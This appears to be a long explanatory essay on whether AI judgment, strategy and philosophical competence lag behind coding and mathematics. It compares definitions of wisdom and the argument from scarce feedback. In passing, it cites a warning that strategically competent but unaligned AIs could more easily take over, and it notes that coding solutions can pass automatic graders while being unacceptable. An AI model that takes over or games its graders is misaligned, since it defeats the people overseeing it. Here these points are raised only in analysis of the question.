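# Whether wisdom-like AI capabilities lag narrow technical ones

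## What does it mean to say that wisdom lags in AI?

In debates about AI safety, the claim that wisdom lags means that AI systems become good at coding, mathematics and science before they become good at judgment, strategy and philosophy. "Wisdom" here refers to a group of skills. Practical judgment is the ability to choose well when goals conflict, facts are missing and no rule settles the matter. Strategic competence is the ability to plan far ahead and foresee the large consequences of a course of action. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions for which there is no agreed method. Researchers who want to build wise AI have fuller definitions, which don't all match. Narrow technical capabilities are skills at solving problems that have clear specifications and answers someone can check. Even proving impressive new theorems counts as narrow in this sense.

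When Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety, it asked whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their raw capabilities. The question combines the claims that a gap will exist, that it will be dangerous, and that it is inevitable. A gap could exist and be harmless, or it could be dangerous but deliberate work could still fix it.

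Most of the systems discussed here are language models. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and a program that predicts text well enough can also answer questions, summarise documents and write code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. When a model only answers questions, a person still decides what to do with the answer, but an agent with poor judgment can act on that judgment for hours before anyone checks.

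Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also use scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is rated, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The rewards are called verifiable when the ratings come from a check such as a known answer or a test that the code must pass. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* credits this kind of training with the recent gains in mathematics and code. A test can establish within seconds whether a program sorts a list correctly, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a treaty was worth signing.

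### Human wisdom and AI wisdom

An older, similar claim is about human wisdom rather than AI's. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), the cosmologist Max Tegmark described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which humanity manages it. Each technological breakthrough helps people make the next one, while wisdom has mostly come from mistakes. People invented the fire extinguisher after fire, and the seat belt after the car. Wisdom could fall behind for a while without much lasting harm because it caught up when needed. But Tegmark argued that humanity may get only one attempt with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or a future strong AI. Following the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, he blamed much of the shortfall on incentives. Countries and firms settle into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, though everyone would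 do better by cooperating.

Tegmark's essay describes AI as one of the technologies that people need wisdom to manage. The newer claim is about AI as a possible source of wisdom, which the essay doesn't discuss. Human wisdom and AI wisdom can each improve without the other. People might grow wiser while AI systems still have poor judgment, or a government might ignore an AI adviser with excellent judgment.

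They are connected because AI may end up doing the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. But human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

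Advice from AI is the obvious remedy for the missing hours, but whether it arrives in time depends on the order in which AI's skills appear. If technical skill comes first, AI will for a while multiply the problems and give little help in handling them. One writer on automating philosophy pictured a humanity with the science and technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. It would have hydrogen bombs more than two centuries before Locke made his case for religious toleration. The comparison is a bit unfair to language models, which learn from texts that include Locke and the philosophers who followed him. For them, the worry is that philosophy stays roughly where it is now while technology moves centuries ahead.

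Good AI advisers wouldn't settle Tegmark's race on their own, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help significantly, but that human brains and institutions would still limit how quickly anyone could make good decisions.

### Three readings of "lag"

People who argue about whether wisdom lags in AI often mean different things by "lag". A level lag means that, on a given date, AI falls further short of human experts in judgment than in technical work. A growth lag means that judgment improves more slowly, whatever its current level. An arrival lag means that judgment reaches a useful threshold later than technical skill does. That threshold depends on the job. A diplomat who checks every line can benefit from a mediocre adviser, but an agent that negotiates unsupervised needs much better judgment.

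Any of these can hold while the other two fail. The scores below are invented, with 100 standing for a good human expert.

| Invented case | Technical skill | Judgment | Lag that exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment catching up | 90 today, gains 10 a year, useful at 90 | 60 today, gains 20 a year, useful at 50 | Level only |
| Judgment slowing down | 60 today, gains 30 a year, useful at 85 | 80 today, gains 10 a year, useful at 85 | Growth only |
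| Judgment with a stricter test | 70 today, gains 10 a year, useful at 80 | 70 today, gains 10 a year, useful at 95 | Arrival only |

In the catching-up case, judgment is 30 points behind technical skill, but it became useful six months ago and the gap is closing. In the slowing-down case, judgment is ahead today and will become useful in six months, compared with ten for technical skill. The two will be equal a year from now, and after that judgment will lag in level as well as growth, which is probably why people confuse the different readings of "lag". In the stricter-test case, the two skills have the same level and pace, but judgment becomes useful 18 months later than technical skill because nobody can rely on the adviser until it is nearly as good as an expert.

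The readings also need different evidence. The growth reading is the hardest to establish because it requires a common scale on which a ten-point gain in coding means the same as a ten-point gain in judgment. The arrival reading requires only an agreed threshold for each ability and the dates when AI crosses them, though agreeing on a threshold for judgment is also hard.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) wrote of AI that "its wisdom has not kept pace". This is a claim about how fast wisdom is growing, but their evidence is mostly about how wise models were at the time. Models made up answers when they should have admitted ignorance, and misjudged their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. They last revised the preprint in May 2025, and a list of failings at that date can't establish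 how fast the failings were shrinking. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, a summary of the same work, Johnson compared AI to a child genius and remarked that nobody would hand a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. Children grow up, so taken literally, the comparison is about when wisdom arrives.

### Eighteen months, worked through

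A delay measured in months can sound minor. How much it matters depends on what happens on the technical side in the meantime.

Take some invented dates. AI reaches expert level in technical work on 1 January 2028 and in judgment on 1 July 2029. Technical progress has a convenient yardstick in the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Let the horizon be eight hours on the first date and let it double every four months. Eighteen months then contain four and a half doublings:

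2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 22.6

The horizon grows about 23-fold, from one working day to about 181 hours (four and a half 40-hour weeks), before judgment reaches expert level.

More generally, the factor is 2^(L/D), where L is the lag in months and D is the doubling time in months. The factor is very sensitive to both because they are in the exponent. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the same 18-month lag gives a factor of about 6. If it doubles every three months, the factor is 64. With a six-month lag and the same four-month doubling time as before, the factor is 2.8.

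Several things could shrink the figure. Shortages of chips, money or good training ideas might slow the doubling. Developers might shorten the lag by working on judgment directly, perhaps with help from technically skilled AI. Users might also find advice worth having well before it reaches expert level. The figure could also grow if judgment stopped improving or if AI sped up AI research. Faster research would shorten the doubling time, so even a constant 18-month lag would matter more with each doubling.

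The factor of 23 measures the length of tasks, and a task 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. A finished piece of AI research must still go through experiments, manufacturing and regulation before it leads to a new weapon or medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold speed-up gives a cruder but more tangible conversion, in which 18 months bring 15 years of ordinary technological change.

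### What hangs on the answer

In practice, the question is whether AI can help people bargain, write treaties and make decisions about AI before it creates the dangers that make those things urgent. For example, if two rival governments are considering a limit on training larger models, each has to foresee how the other might cheat, what inspectors could detect and which concessions it would regret in five years. An AI that reasons well about these matters would be very useful while a treaty is still possible. If it arrives eighteen months later, it may be too late to help with the treaty and only able to advise on the consequences of not having one.

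MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some challenges to arrive before aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that also pursues the aims people intended. Because those challenges can't be left for superintelligence to solve, MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start work now on AI tools for finding out what is true, making deals and advising on decisions, so that the tools are widely used by the time progress accelerates.

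The most consequential decision may be whether to let AI build its own successors. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests that AIs with enough strategic competence might recognise that repeated self-improvement is too dangerous while they remain poor at philosophy, strategy or alignment (the work of making AI pursue intended goals), and might then help humans arrange a pause. But developing this competence earlier is not necessarily good because, as the paper warns, it would make it easier for those AIs to take over if they are not themselves aligned.

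The stakes may be lower than all this implies. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong and still get by. An AI that isn't working against its users can often just ask them. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is seriously worried only about mistakes that become permanent and situations where the AI can't ask, for instance because there is no time or no human could follow the question. His examples include early decisions about global governance and the reasoning that AIs apply in conflict and negotiation. These cases are far fewer, but they include bargaining and treaties.

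### The main camps

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* reports Wei Dai's view that AI is worse than people at philosophy and leans even more heavily than they do towards short tasks with easily checked results. Johnson and colleagues also see a gap and propose to narrow it by training metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability eventually by default, and is more concerned about disposition, meaning whether AIs will actually reason in ways humans would endorse. Those who regard philosophy as one science among others are less pessimistic about whether it will keep pace. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that AI keeps gaining skills it used to lack, so the simplest extrapolation is that it will learn to do what it now does badly, possibly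 including strategic planning.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Philosophical Multicore describes skills arriving at different times, from short snippets of code in 2021 to autonomous programming in 2025. That history counts against a permanent gap but is compatible with an 18-month one.

Some parts of wisdom may also lag more than others. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests that high-level strategy may be much easier to train than philosophy, because the target is clearer and developers can build on lower-level strategy, which they already know how to train. One commenter on the post expects strategic competence to largely track general model capabilities anyway. If so, AI could become good at strategy as general capabilities improve but remain poor at philosophy, and could then plan well for goals it cannot competently examine.

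## How do proposals for wise AI and AI for epistemics define wisdom?

Whether AI's wisdom lags its narrow technical abilities depends partly on what "wisdom" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), analytic epistemologists today pay less attention to wisdom than to other intellectual goods, although thinkers as different as Boethius, Avicenna and Maimonides ranked it highest. People who want wiser AI have mostly written their own definitions.

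To be useful here, a definition has to describe observable behaviour and should distinguish wisdom from general intelligence. One test of that distinction is whether two models with equal scores in mathematics and coding could get different scores for wisdom. If they couldn't, wisdom would be another name for general intelligence. It might still have an arrival lag, but not a lag in level or growth.

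### Managing one's own thinking

Johnson and colleagues, whose article *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026, define wisdom by what it is for. Wisdom solves intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't handle. To optimise, a person needs a single scale for comparing outcomes, a probability for each outcome, and enough time to do the calculation. Any of these can be missing:

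- **The scale.** Two values may have no common measure, or the choice may change what the chooser wants, as becoming a parent can.
- **The probabilities.** Nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. Tiny differences at the start may lead to very different results, the situation may keep changing, or it may be unlike anything the person has met before.
- **The calculation.** A best answer may exist but take an impossible amount of computing to find.

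The last of these, intractability, doesn't fit the claim that AI is unwise. Chess is far too large for anyone to calculate completely, but computers have beaten the best human players for decades. Since AI can be superhuman at some intractable problems, intractability alone isn't enough to identify where it is weak.

People handle intractable problems with two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies produce a possible answer. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense.

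In a hypothetical case, Ana has to decide whether to press her father to move in with her. He is 81, lives alone and has just fallen in his kitchen. There is no common scale for weighing his safety against his independence. His health will keep changing, and after six months with her he may want different things.

Ana has plenty of object-level strategies. She believes that families should care for their relatives, but also that adults should run their own lives. She remembers that her aunt did well after a similar move. A clinic's scoring sheet puts her father at high risk of another fall, but fall risk is only one of the things she cares about.

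Metacognition helps Ana decide what to do with all this. She realises that she doesn't know why her father fell (intellectual humility), so she asks a physiotherapist, who says he tripped on a loose rug, and she accepts that answer over her own guess (epistemic deference). She asks her father what he dreads most (perspective seeking), and he says losing his friends, who all live on his street. Her aunt had no friends nearby when she moved, so the aunt's case is a weaker precedent than it seemed (context adaptability). Ana imagines a good year and a bad year under each plan (scenario flexibility), and weighs her brother's worries against her father's wishes (viewpoint balancing). Finally, she checks whether the answer is plausible, and decides it would be absurd to move her father away from his friends because of a loose rug. She removes the rug, buys him an alarm, and agrees to discuss the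 question again in three months.

Johnson and colleagues call these six skills perspectival metacognition, because they coordinate different points of view. An AI adviser would show them by asking about the fall before recommending anything, noticing how the aunt's case differed, and changing its advice when the answers changed. Changing its advice matters most, because a model can easily learn to recommend humility and other perspectives in every reply. If Ana's father had left the gas on three times that week, a good adviser would stop balancing viewpoints and tell her to act that day. A good test would therefore include pairs of cases that look alike but need different responses.

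The proposed benchmark starts from tasks that psychologists already use to measure wise reasoning in people. A participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. For AI, researchers would write new and more detailed dilemmas, so that models couldn't rely on examples from their training data. Some would be about the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could score the responses if their scores agreed with those of human raters. The raters would judge the reasoning as well as the final choice, because poor reasoning can lead to a good choice by luck.

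Researchers can already test one narrow part of metacognition separately from general intelligence. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One reports 60% confidence every time, while the other reports 95% on the questions it gets right and 5% on those it gets wrong. The models are equally accurate, but only the second model's confidence scores show a user which answers to trust. Nobody has an equally clean way to test the richer skills that Ana used, where a more intelligent model might score higher simply by writing more convincing reflections.

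The scheme also has a moral gap, because a con artist could do everything Ana did to get the father's house. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that metacognition is only part of wisdom, and that most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for others and the common good. They suggest that such concern may often be the best policy even for a selfish person who deals with the same people repeatedly or has a reputation to protect, but neither reason applies to a con artist who leaves town after the sale. If concern for others is part of wisdom, researchers need to know what an AI model tends to do as well as what it can do.

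### The evidence that wisdom has not kept pace

Johnson and colleagues credit language models with some metacognition. Models can classify mathematics problems by the method that solves them, and on easier problems they can judge whether a step was in the right direction. They also do well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations. The evidence for a lag is that models also invent answers and misjudge themselves.

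These failings are real, but they only weakly support a claim about wisdom in particular. Most of them concern questions with a right answer, such as whether a model knows a fact or can do a task. The article's thesis is about perspectival metacognition, which deals with conflicting standpoints that nobody can simply mark right or wrong. The article itself distinguishes this from the kind of self-monitoring that most of its examples involve.

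They have even less evidence that AI is weakest at perspectival metacognition. They infer this from the fact that researchers have studied it less than object-level strategies. That neglect is a good reason to investigate the skill, but it is little evidence of how well models already perform. The studies they cite for the failings also date from 2024 and 2025, so at most these are evidence of poor self-knowledge in models that developers have since replaced.

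### Distrusting a plan that looks good

Several other definitions come from an essay competition that drew 90 entries. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, presents the 14 prize-winning entries with the judges' criticisms in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. One winner, Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, has a theory much like Johnson and colleagues' but with a more specific mechanism. It describes wise thinking as first making a plan that looks good, then asking how plans of that sort, made in that way, usually turn out.

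One example is reading in bed. It is one in the morning, you have an early appointment, and another chapter will take 15 minutes. Losing 15 minutes of sleep hardly matters, so you read on. You reason the same way after each chapter until it is 6:40 and you have made about 23 decisions, each sensible when considered alone. A week later, a clever but unwise reader repeats the calculation and gets the same answer, while a wise reader remembers what happened last time, distrusts the calculation and goes to sleep.

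Ruthenis also sketches this formally. Let X be an action and Y its result. In the world, X causes Y. A planner reasons in the opposite direction, from a desired result to an action that should bring it about, which Ruthenis writes as Y → X. Wisdom takes this whole habit of reasoning as its input and predicts what results it really produces:

(Y → X) → Y

In the example of the reader, Y is being rested and X is when to put down the book. The habit Y → X is to read one more chapter whenever doing so would mean losing only a little sleep. Wisdom here means predicting that someone with this habit will be exhausted. Ruthenis calls some of this formalism fairly shaky, especially where it applies to beliefs rather than plans.

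A researcher could test this skill by giving a model the same plan twice, once with a record of similar plans that failed and once with a record of similar plans that worked. A model that gives the plan the same chance of success both times lacks the skill. Some of the records should be misleading, because people can overuse this sort of check, as when someone never starts a good business because most new businesses fail. Two models that are equally good at analysing a plan's details might score very differently on this test, so it may measure something separate from that ability.

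Ruthenis nevertheless expects the gap between cleverness and wisdom to close, because wisdom is an extra technique for making correct plans and any AI that plans over long periods would benefit from acquiring it. People usually become wise about a subject only after long experience, but in principle a reasoner with enough computing power could work out the lessons without it. If so, wisdom would not lag permanently, but it could lag for a time because working out what a habit leads to takes more effort than following it.

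The argument includes a reason for AI to become wise but no estimate of when it will. David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, also doubted that the definition covers all of wisdom. In comments that AI Impacts published, he wrote that Ruthenis had captured one characteristic thing that wise people do. Ana's conversation with her father, for instance, was more about discovering what mattered to him than about distrusting her own plans.

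### Using accumulated experience

Rudolf Laine, who won the competition's largest prize, connects wisdom with experience. He distinguishes between direct and amortised optimisation as ways to solve a problem. In direct optimisation, the solver searches on the spot, estimating the value of each possible action and picking the one with the highest value. In amortised optimisation, the solver applies what earlier searches found, whether its own or other people's. A chess player optimises directly when calculating ten moves ahead and uses amortised optimisation when recognising the position from old games.

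Much of what people call wisdom is amortised. Laine's example is an arrow that the Fuegians of South America made in 14 steps, using seven tools and six materials. No single person invented the method, and each generation learned it from its elders. On this account, a wise person makes good use of what earlier effort has produced.

This definition almost reverses the claim that wisdom lags. If wisdom were simply distilled experience, language models should have more wisdom than intelligence, because they are products of amortised optimisation. Training distils an enormous record of human thought into a system that can then answer quickly. Laine compared a rumoured figure for training GPT-4, about 10^25 arithmetic operations, with the roughly 5 × 10^14 operations it uses to write each token (a word or part of a word). By those figures, training took as much computation as writing 20 billion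 tokens.

Laine didn't conclude that it does, because models at the time seemed to understand the world less well than people and were bad at judging what to believe. Newer models also use much more computation to reason before they answer, which makes them more like direct optimisers than GPT-4 was.

Manley raised a more fundamental objection in a comment on the original essay, which made a bolder claim than the revised one. Manley pointed out that people who copy a custom out of superstition also rely on amortised optimisation. In Manley's view, an arrow-maker is wise because they know that many generations have improved the method and that a new design would probably be worse. Wisdom would then lie in the explicit reasoning about when to trust experience.

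Laine gives an example that supports the opposite view. Manioc, a South American root, contains a slow-acting poison that the traditional preparation removes. A sceptical villager might try just boiling it, find that nobody falls ill and persuade everyone to save the effort. Twenty years later they would become sick without suspecting why. The villagers who kept to the custom were right to do so, even though they couldn't have explained it.

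Oscar Delaney, a runner-up in the competition, treats this opacity as a reason not to build wise AI. According to AI Impacts' summary, Delaney takes wisdom to be intuitive rather than carefully reasoned, and thinks humans must be able to check the justifications of early advanced systems. On that definition, a lag in wisdom might be welcome. But the definition fits Ana poorly, because she could explain her reason for every step.

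A researcher could test the skill Laine describes by giving a model new problems and a file of precedents, some useful and some out of date. The score would depend on how much the useful precedents helped the model and how much the outdated ones misled it. A model that excels at searching from scratch could still do badly. But the skill may matter less just when people are most worried about a lag, because old experience is a worse guide when the world changes quickly. Laine expects amortised optimisation to become relatively less important as AI speeds up growth, though not irrelevant.

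### Avoiding large errors and having good goals

Another set of entries, on "artificial wisdom", defines wisdom by its results, as thinking or planning that avoids large-scale errors, including failing to do something important. For example, a clever planner might win a war efficiently without first asking, as a wise one would, whether to fight it.

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, also runners-up, want AI advisers to governments to answer the questions people should have asked as well as the ones they did, which would count as wise behaviour. This is fairly easy to test on a small scale. A researcher could ask a model for the cheapest way to build a dam and include, deep in the documents, a survey showing an earthquake fault under the site. The model would fail if it returned an excellent budget but didn't mention the fault.

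Real large-scale errors are much harder to score because they are rare and may take decades to become obvious, and because a reckless decision can turn out well by luck. Defining wisdom by results also makes it hard to separate from general intelligence, since almost any ability can prevent a disaster. An engineer who catches an arithmetic mistake in a reactor design has avoided a large-scale error, but most people would call that competence rather than wisdom.

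The artificial wisdom series offers a second definition of wisdom as having good goals, both final goals and the smaller ones that serve them. Many AI safety researchers hold that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. If so, an AI could become better at everything and still have bad final goals, so general progress would not be enough to close the gap between wisdom and technical ability. Choosing good smaller goals is a skill similar to strategy, but having good final goals is a matter of disposition, which tests of ability don't measure.

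### Understanding the world and building things

Some proposals don't use the word "wisdom" and instead list the subjects in which AI should improve. AI for epistemics is work on making AI help people find out what is true and decide well. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes judging this by comparing pairs of abilities.

Forethought distinguishes understanding from building, which is the comparison closest to the present question. Understanding covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building covers coding, AI research, biological research and making robots. Forethought gives four reasons to treat them separately. Builders usually get better feedback from experiments, and precise mathematical models help them more. Their work also divides more easily into specialised parts, while understanding draws on messy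 information from many fields. Finally, politics distorts beliefs about how the world works more than it distorts engineering. All four reasons have exceptions, and Forethought suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building.

Because the definition compares two kinds of skill, it accounts for general gains in intelligence. If a new model improves equally at forecasting and coding, its understanding hasn't improved relative to its ability to build. Forecasting is also easy to score, because predictions can eventually be checked against events. But this makes it a poor proxy for the other skills on the list. A model could become an excellent forecaster by practicing on millions of resolved questions and still be bad at philosophy, which has no comparable set of resolved questions.

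A second comparison is between how well an AI persuades people of true claims and how well it persuades them of any claim. Suppose two models each convince 30 out of 100 listeners of a true claim, but the first also convinces 25 of a false claim, while the second convinces only 10. The second model is much safer to listen to. Forethought points to a test in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. Part of that advantage may come from the listeners, since true claims usually have better evidence behind them.

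The third comparison is between what developers can get an AI to do for their goals and what it could do for its own. Even if an AI has no goals of its own, its developers may be able to use its full ability only where they can measure success. They could then get it to develop a powerful new technology, but not to forecast reliably whether releasing that technology would be a catastrophe. To users this would look like a lack of judgment, even though the AI might have the knowledge they wanted.

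Wei Dai further divides wisdom into strategic and philosophical competence. Real-world outcomes provide little feedback on either, so both depend on human evaluators. The obvious test of strategic competence is whether an AI would favour a pause in self-improvement, but a correct answer alone would be weak evidence because, as one reader of the proposal remarked, a model with decent general reasoning could notice that experts disagree dramatically about the danger and recommend slowing down for that reason. A better test would require the AI to plan the pause, including who has to agree to it, how they would detect cheating and what happens if one country refuses.

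It is much less clear what deserves a high mark in philosophy. Two professors may agree that an essay on consciousness is careful but disagree completely about whether it is right. Carlsmith's "human-like philosophy" is judged by whether humans would endorse the reasoning. This gives examiners a standard but leaves open whether the reasoning humans endorse is good. A test can still detect contradictions and bad arguments. It will be worst at recognising a correct new idea that most philosophers reject, which is where a very competent AI would be most valuable.

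### Living a life

All the definitions so far allow a machine to become wise by behaving in the right way. Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, argue that behaviour is not enough, because wisdom develops over a life through meaningful experience and what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls resonance, a relationship in which a person and the world respond to and change each other. Resonance involves the body, the emotions and a search for purpose. The argument also draws on theories that treat thinking as something a whole living body does in its surroundings. On this view, language models can produce wise sentences without being wise because they have no such life.

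Their survey adds little to the argument. In December 2023 they collected 191 responses, 144 of them complete, from people with an average age of 33. They defined resonance for participants and asked them to recall a time when they had experienced it. People wrote about nature, personal growth, empathy, community and conversation. The answers describe how people experience resonance, but they can't establish that wisdom requires it, a claim that comes from the theory, because the main question wasn't about wisdom.

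If the theory is right, the gap is permanent for any AI that has no body and no life of its own, and more training data wouldn't close it. Peschl and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the strength of their conclusion. They write that language models are unable to embody wisdom, but also that these systems can be wise to a very limited extent, and they usually limit the claim to current technology. The gap might not apply to a robot that grew up among people.

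A natural objection is that this definition rules out wise AI by stipulation, when the question should be decided by evidence. Suppose that diplomats spend ten years comparing anonymous advice from experienced colleagues and from an AI, and the AI's advice consistently leads to better treaties. The AI still wouldn't be wise under the embodied definition. That may be a correct use of the word, but it wouldn't matter to a government choosing an adviser, which wants to know whether the advice is good. The definition can't help with that, because no advice could ever satisfy it.

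A better version of the embodied view might predict that an adviser that has never been afraid, grieved or lived with the results of a bad decision will reliably miss things that matter to people who have. Researchers could test this by comparing anonymous advice on, say, bereavement and tax. If AI did just as well on bereavement, the prediction would fail. If it did worse, and stayed worse as models improved in other ways, that would be evidence for the embodied view's claim of a lasting lag.

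Definitions that imply no lag can also be accused of stipulating their conclusion. If wisdom is distilled experience, language models are wise almost by definition. If it is just another technique for making good plans, capable AI is bound to acquire it. Each definition partly settles whether wisdom lags, so it is safer to ask whether AI lags in the particular behaviours each one describes.

| What wisdom is | How to test it | Separable from general intelligence? | What it implies about a lag |
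| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managing one's own strategies (Johnson and colleagues) | Rated reasoning on new dilemmas, in pairs that look alike but need different responses | Yes for confidence, uncertain for the rest | Possible, and training might close it |
| Checking how one's plans usually turn out (Ruthenis) | The same plan with different records of past results | Probably | Temporary |
| Using accumulated experience (Laine) | New problems with useful and outdated precedents | Probably | Language models may be ahead |
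| Avoiding large-scale errors (artificial wisdom) | Flaws hidden in a plan, and long-term results | Poorly | Hard to detect for years |
| Having good final goals (artificial wisdom) | What a model does when it could do otherwise | Yes, as a disposition | General progress need not close it |
| Understanding, compared with building (Forethought) | Forecasts and strategic analysis, set against coding | Yes, by comparison | Could go either way |
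| Strategic competence (Wei Dai) | Detailed plans for difficult negotiations | Uncertain | Probably shorter than for philosophy |
| Philosophical competence (Wei Dai) | Expert judgment of arguments | Uncertain, because experts disagree | Probably the longest |
| Living in resonance with the world (Peschl and colleagues) | None based on performance alone | Yes, by definition | Permanent without a body and a life |

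## Does scarce feedback make judgment harder to train than coding or mathematics?

The best-known reason to expect a lag is that nobody can quickly or reliably mark most of the behaviours in the table above. If models get good at something mainly through practice in training with quick, reliable marking, these behaviours will improve slowly.

### How a model learns from automatic checks

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A short program awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Those differences determine how strongly the training encourages or discourages each attempt, and nobody has to find the errors in the failed ones. If all eight fail, though, every reward equals the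 average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Ten thousand copies of a model, each checked once a minute, produce 14.4 million graded attempts a day:

10,000 × 60 × 24 = 14,400,000

This doesn't take unusual hardware, at least for small models. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, put a small model through 61,440 graded attempts at mathematics problems in 2.6 hours on one machine with eight chips. That is about 394 attempts a minute, so 25 such machines could run nearly ten thousand a minute.

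Automatic checks have gaps even in coding, where a repair can pass its tests and still be bad code. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

### When there is nothing to check

Suppose a government asks a model whether to stop selling advanced chips to a rival, and the effects take two years to appear. In that time, the copies practising mathematics complete about 10.5 billion graded attempts. The government gets one result, which is noisy because an election or a drought can make a good decision turn out badly. It also never finds out what would have happened otherwise, because it can't both stop the sales and continue them, whereas the model could attempt the same mathematics problem eight times from the same starting point.

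The noise alone is expensive. Say the better of two policies succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. By a common statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of trials needed for each policy is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

or 768 in all. The ten thousand copies get through 768 attempts in under five seconds. A country that faced ten comparable decisions a year would need 77 years.

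Delayed feedback is manageable when there are many similar cases. If a thousand companies decide whether to open a second factory, the results arrive within the same few years, and old business records already contain thousands more examples. A nuclear crisis or a first treaty on AI training has few precedents, and those differ in important ways. Some decisions couldn't be scored even with a complete record of their consequences, because people disagree about how to weigh safety against freedom. Many ordinary professions have a milder form of this problem. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) lists law, healthcare, business and economics among the fields to which rule-based checking doesn't naturally extend.

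### Learning less from each example

In comments from 2026, Dai argues that scarce feedback should hurt AI more than it hurts people. AI training needs either massive amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy and long-range strategy have neither. Models learn much less than humans do from each example and compensate by using far more examples, which they can't do where examples are scarce.

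As a made-up example, suppose a person needs 1,000 cases to become competent at something and a model needs a million. In coding, the ten thousand copies get a million cases in 100 minutes. But if history contains only 300 well-documented crises, a person who studies them all has 30% of the cases they need, while the model has 0.03% and can't get more by reading faster.

However, models' original training text includes memoirs, histories and strategy manuals, and later training may only have to bring out what models learned from it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with automatic checks stayed within the limits of their earlier abilities. If later training only brings out existing abilities, the original text matters more, relative to feedback, than the numbers above would lead us to expect.

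Reed thinks the available text is the wrong kind for learning strategy. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but negotiators mostly leave descriptions of negotiating, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Even a model that learned as efficiently as a person would gain little if nobody had recorded the relevant steps. This argument seems right for tacit skills, such as knowing when the other side is bluffing. It is less convincing for government strategy, where much of the work consists of memos, cables and draft treaties, though many are secret.

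The essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that humans acquire literary taste and scientific judgment from noisy, partial signals, so the lack of clean feedback can't be the real bottleneck. It attributes the problem to models' lack of agency, meaning that they have too little control over what they explore before feedback arrives. A junior diplomat, for example, can try an argument at lunch, see that it fails and try another in the afternoon, rather than wait two years to learn something. If the essay is right, judgment might improve once models can choose their own experiments, even if feedback from final outcomes remains scarce.

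Strategy may still be easier to train than philosophy, as Dai suggests, because people broadly agree on what it means for a plan to achieve its goal and because a model can learn simpler strategic skills first. It can practise on games that end in an hour, then on software projects that take a week, then on running a small business for a quarter. Philosophy has no obvious starting point of this kind, and people dispute whether it has a method at all. But the most advanced strategic tasks also provide the least feedback, and a model can plan software projects very well without ever having had to decide whether a project should exist.

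However, Dai has also suggested that strategy and philosophy apparently don't have to wait for experiments, so AI might speed them up more than it speeds up experimental science. Feedback from a cancer trial can take as long as feedback from a treaty, so the feedback argument gives a stronger reason to expect judgment to lag behind coding and mathematics than behind medicine.

### Graders who can't see the outcome

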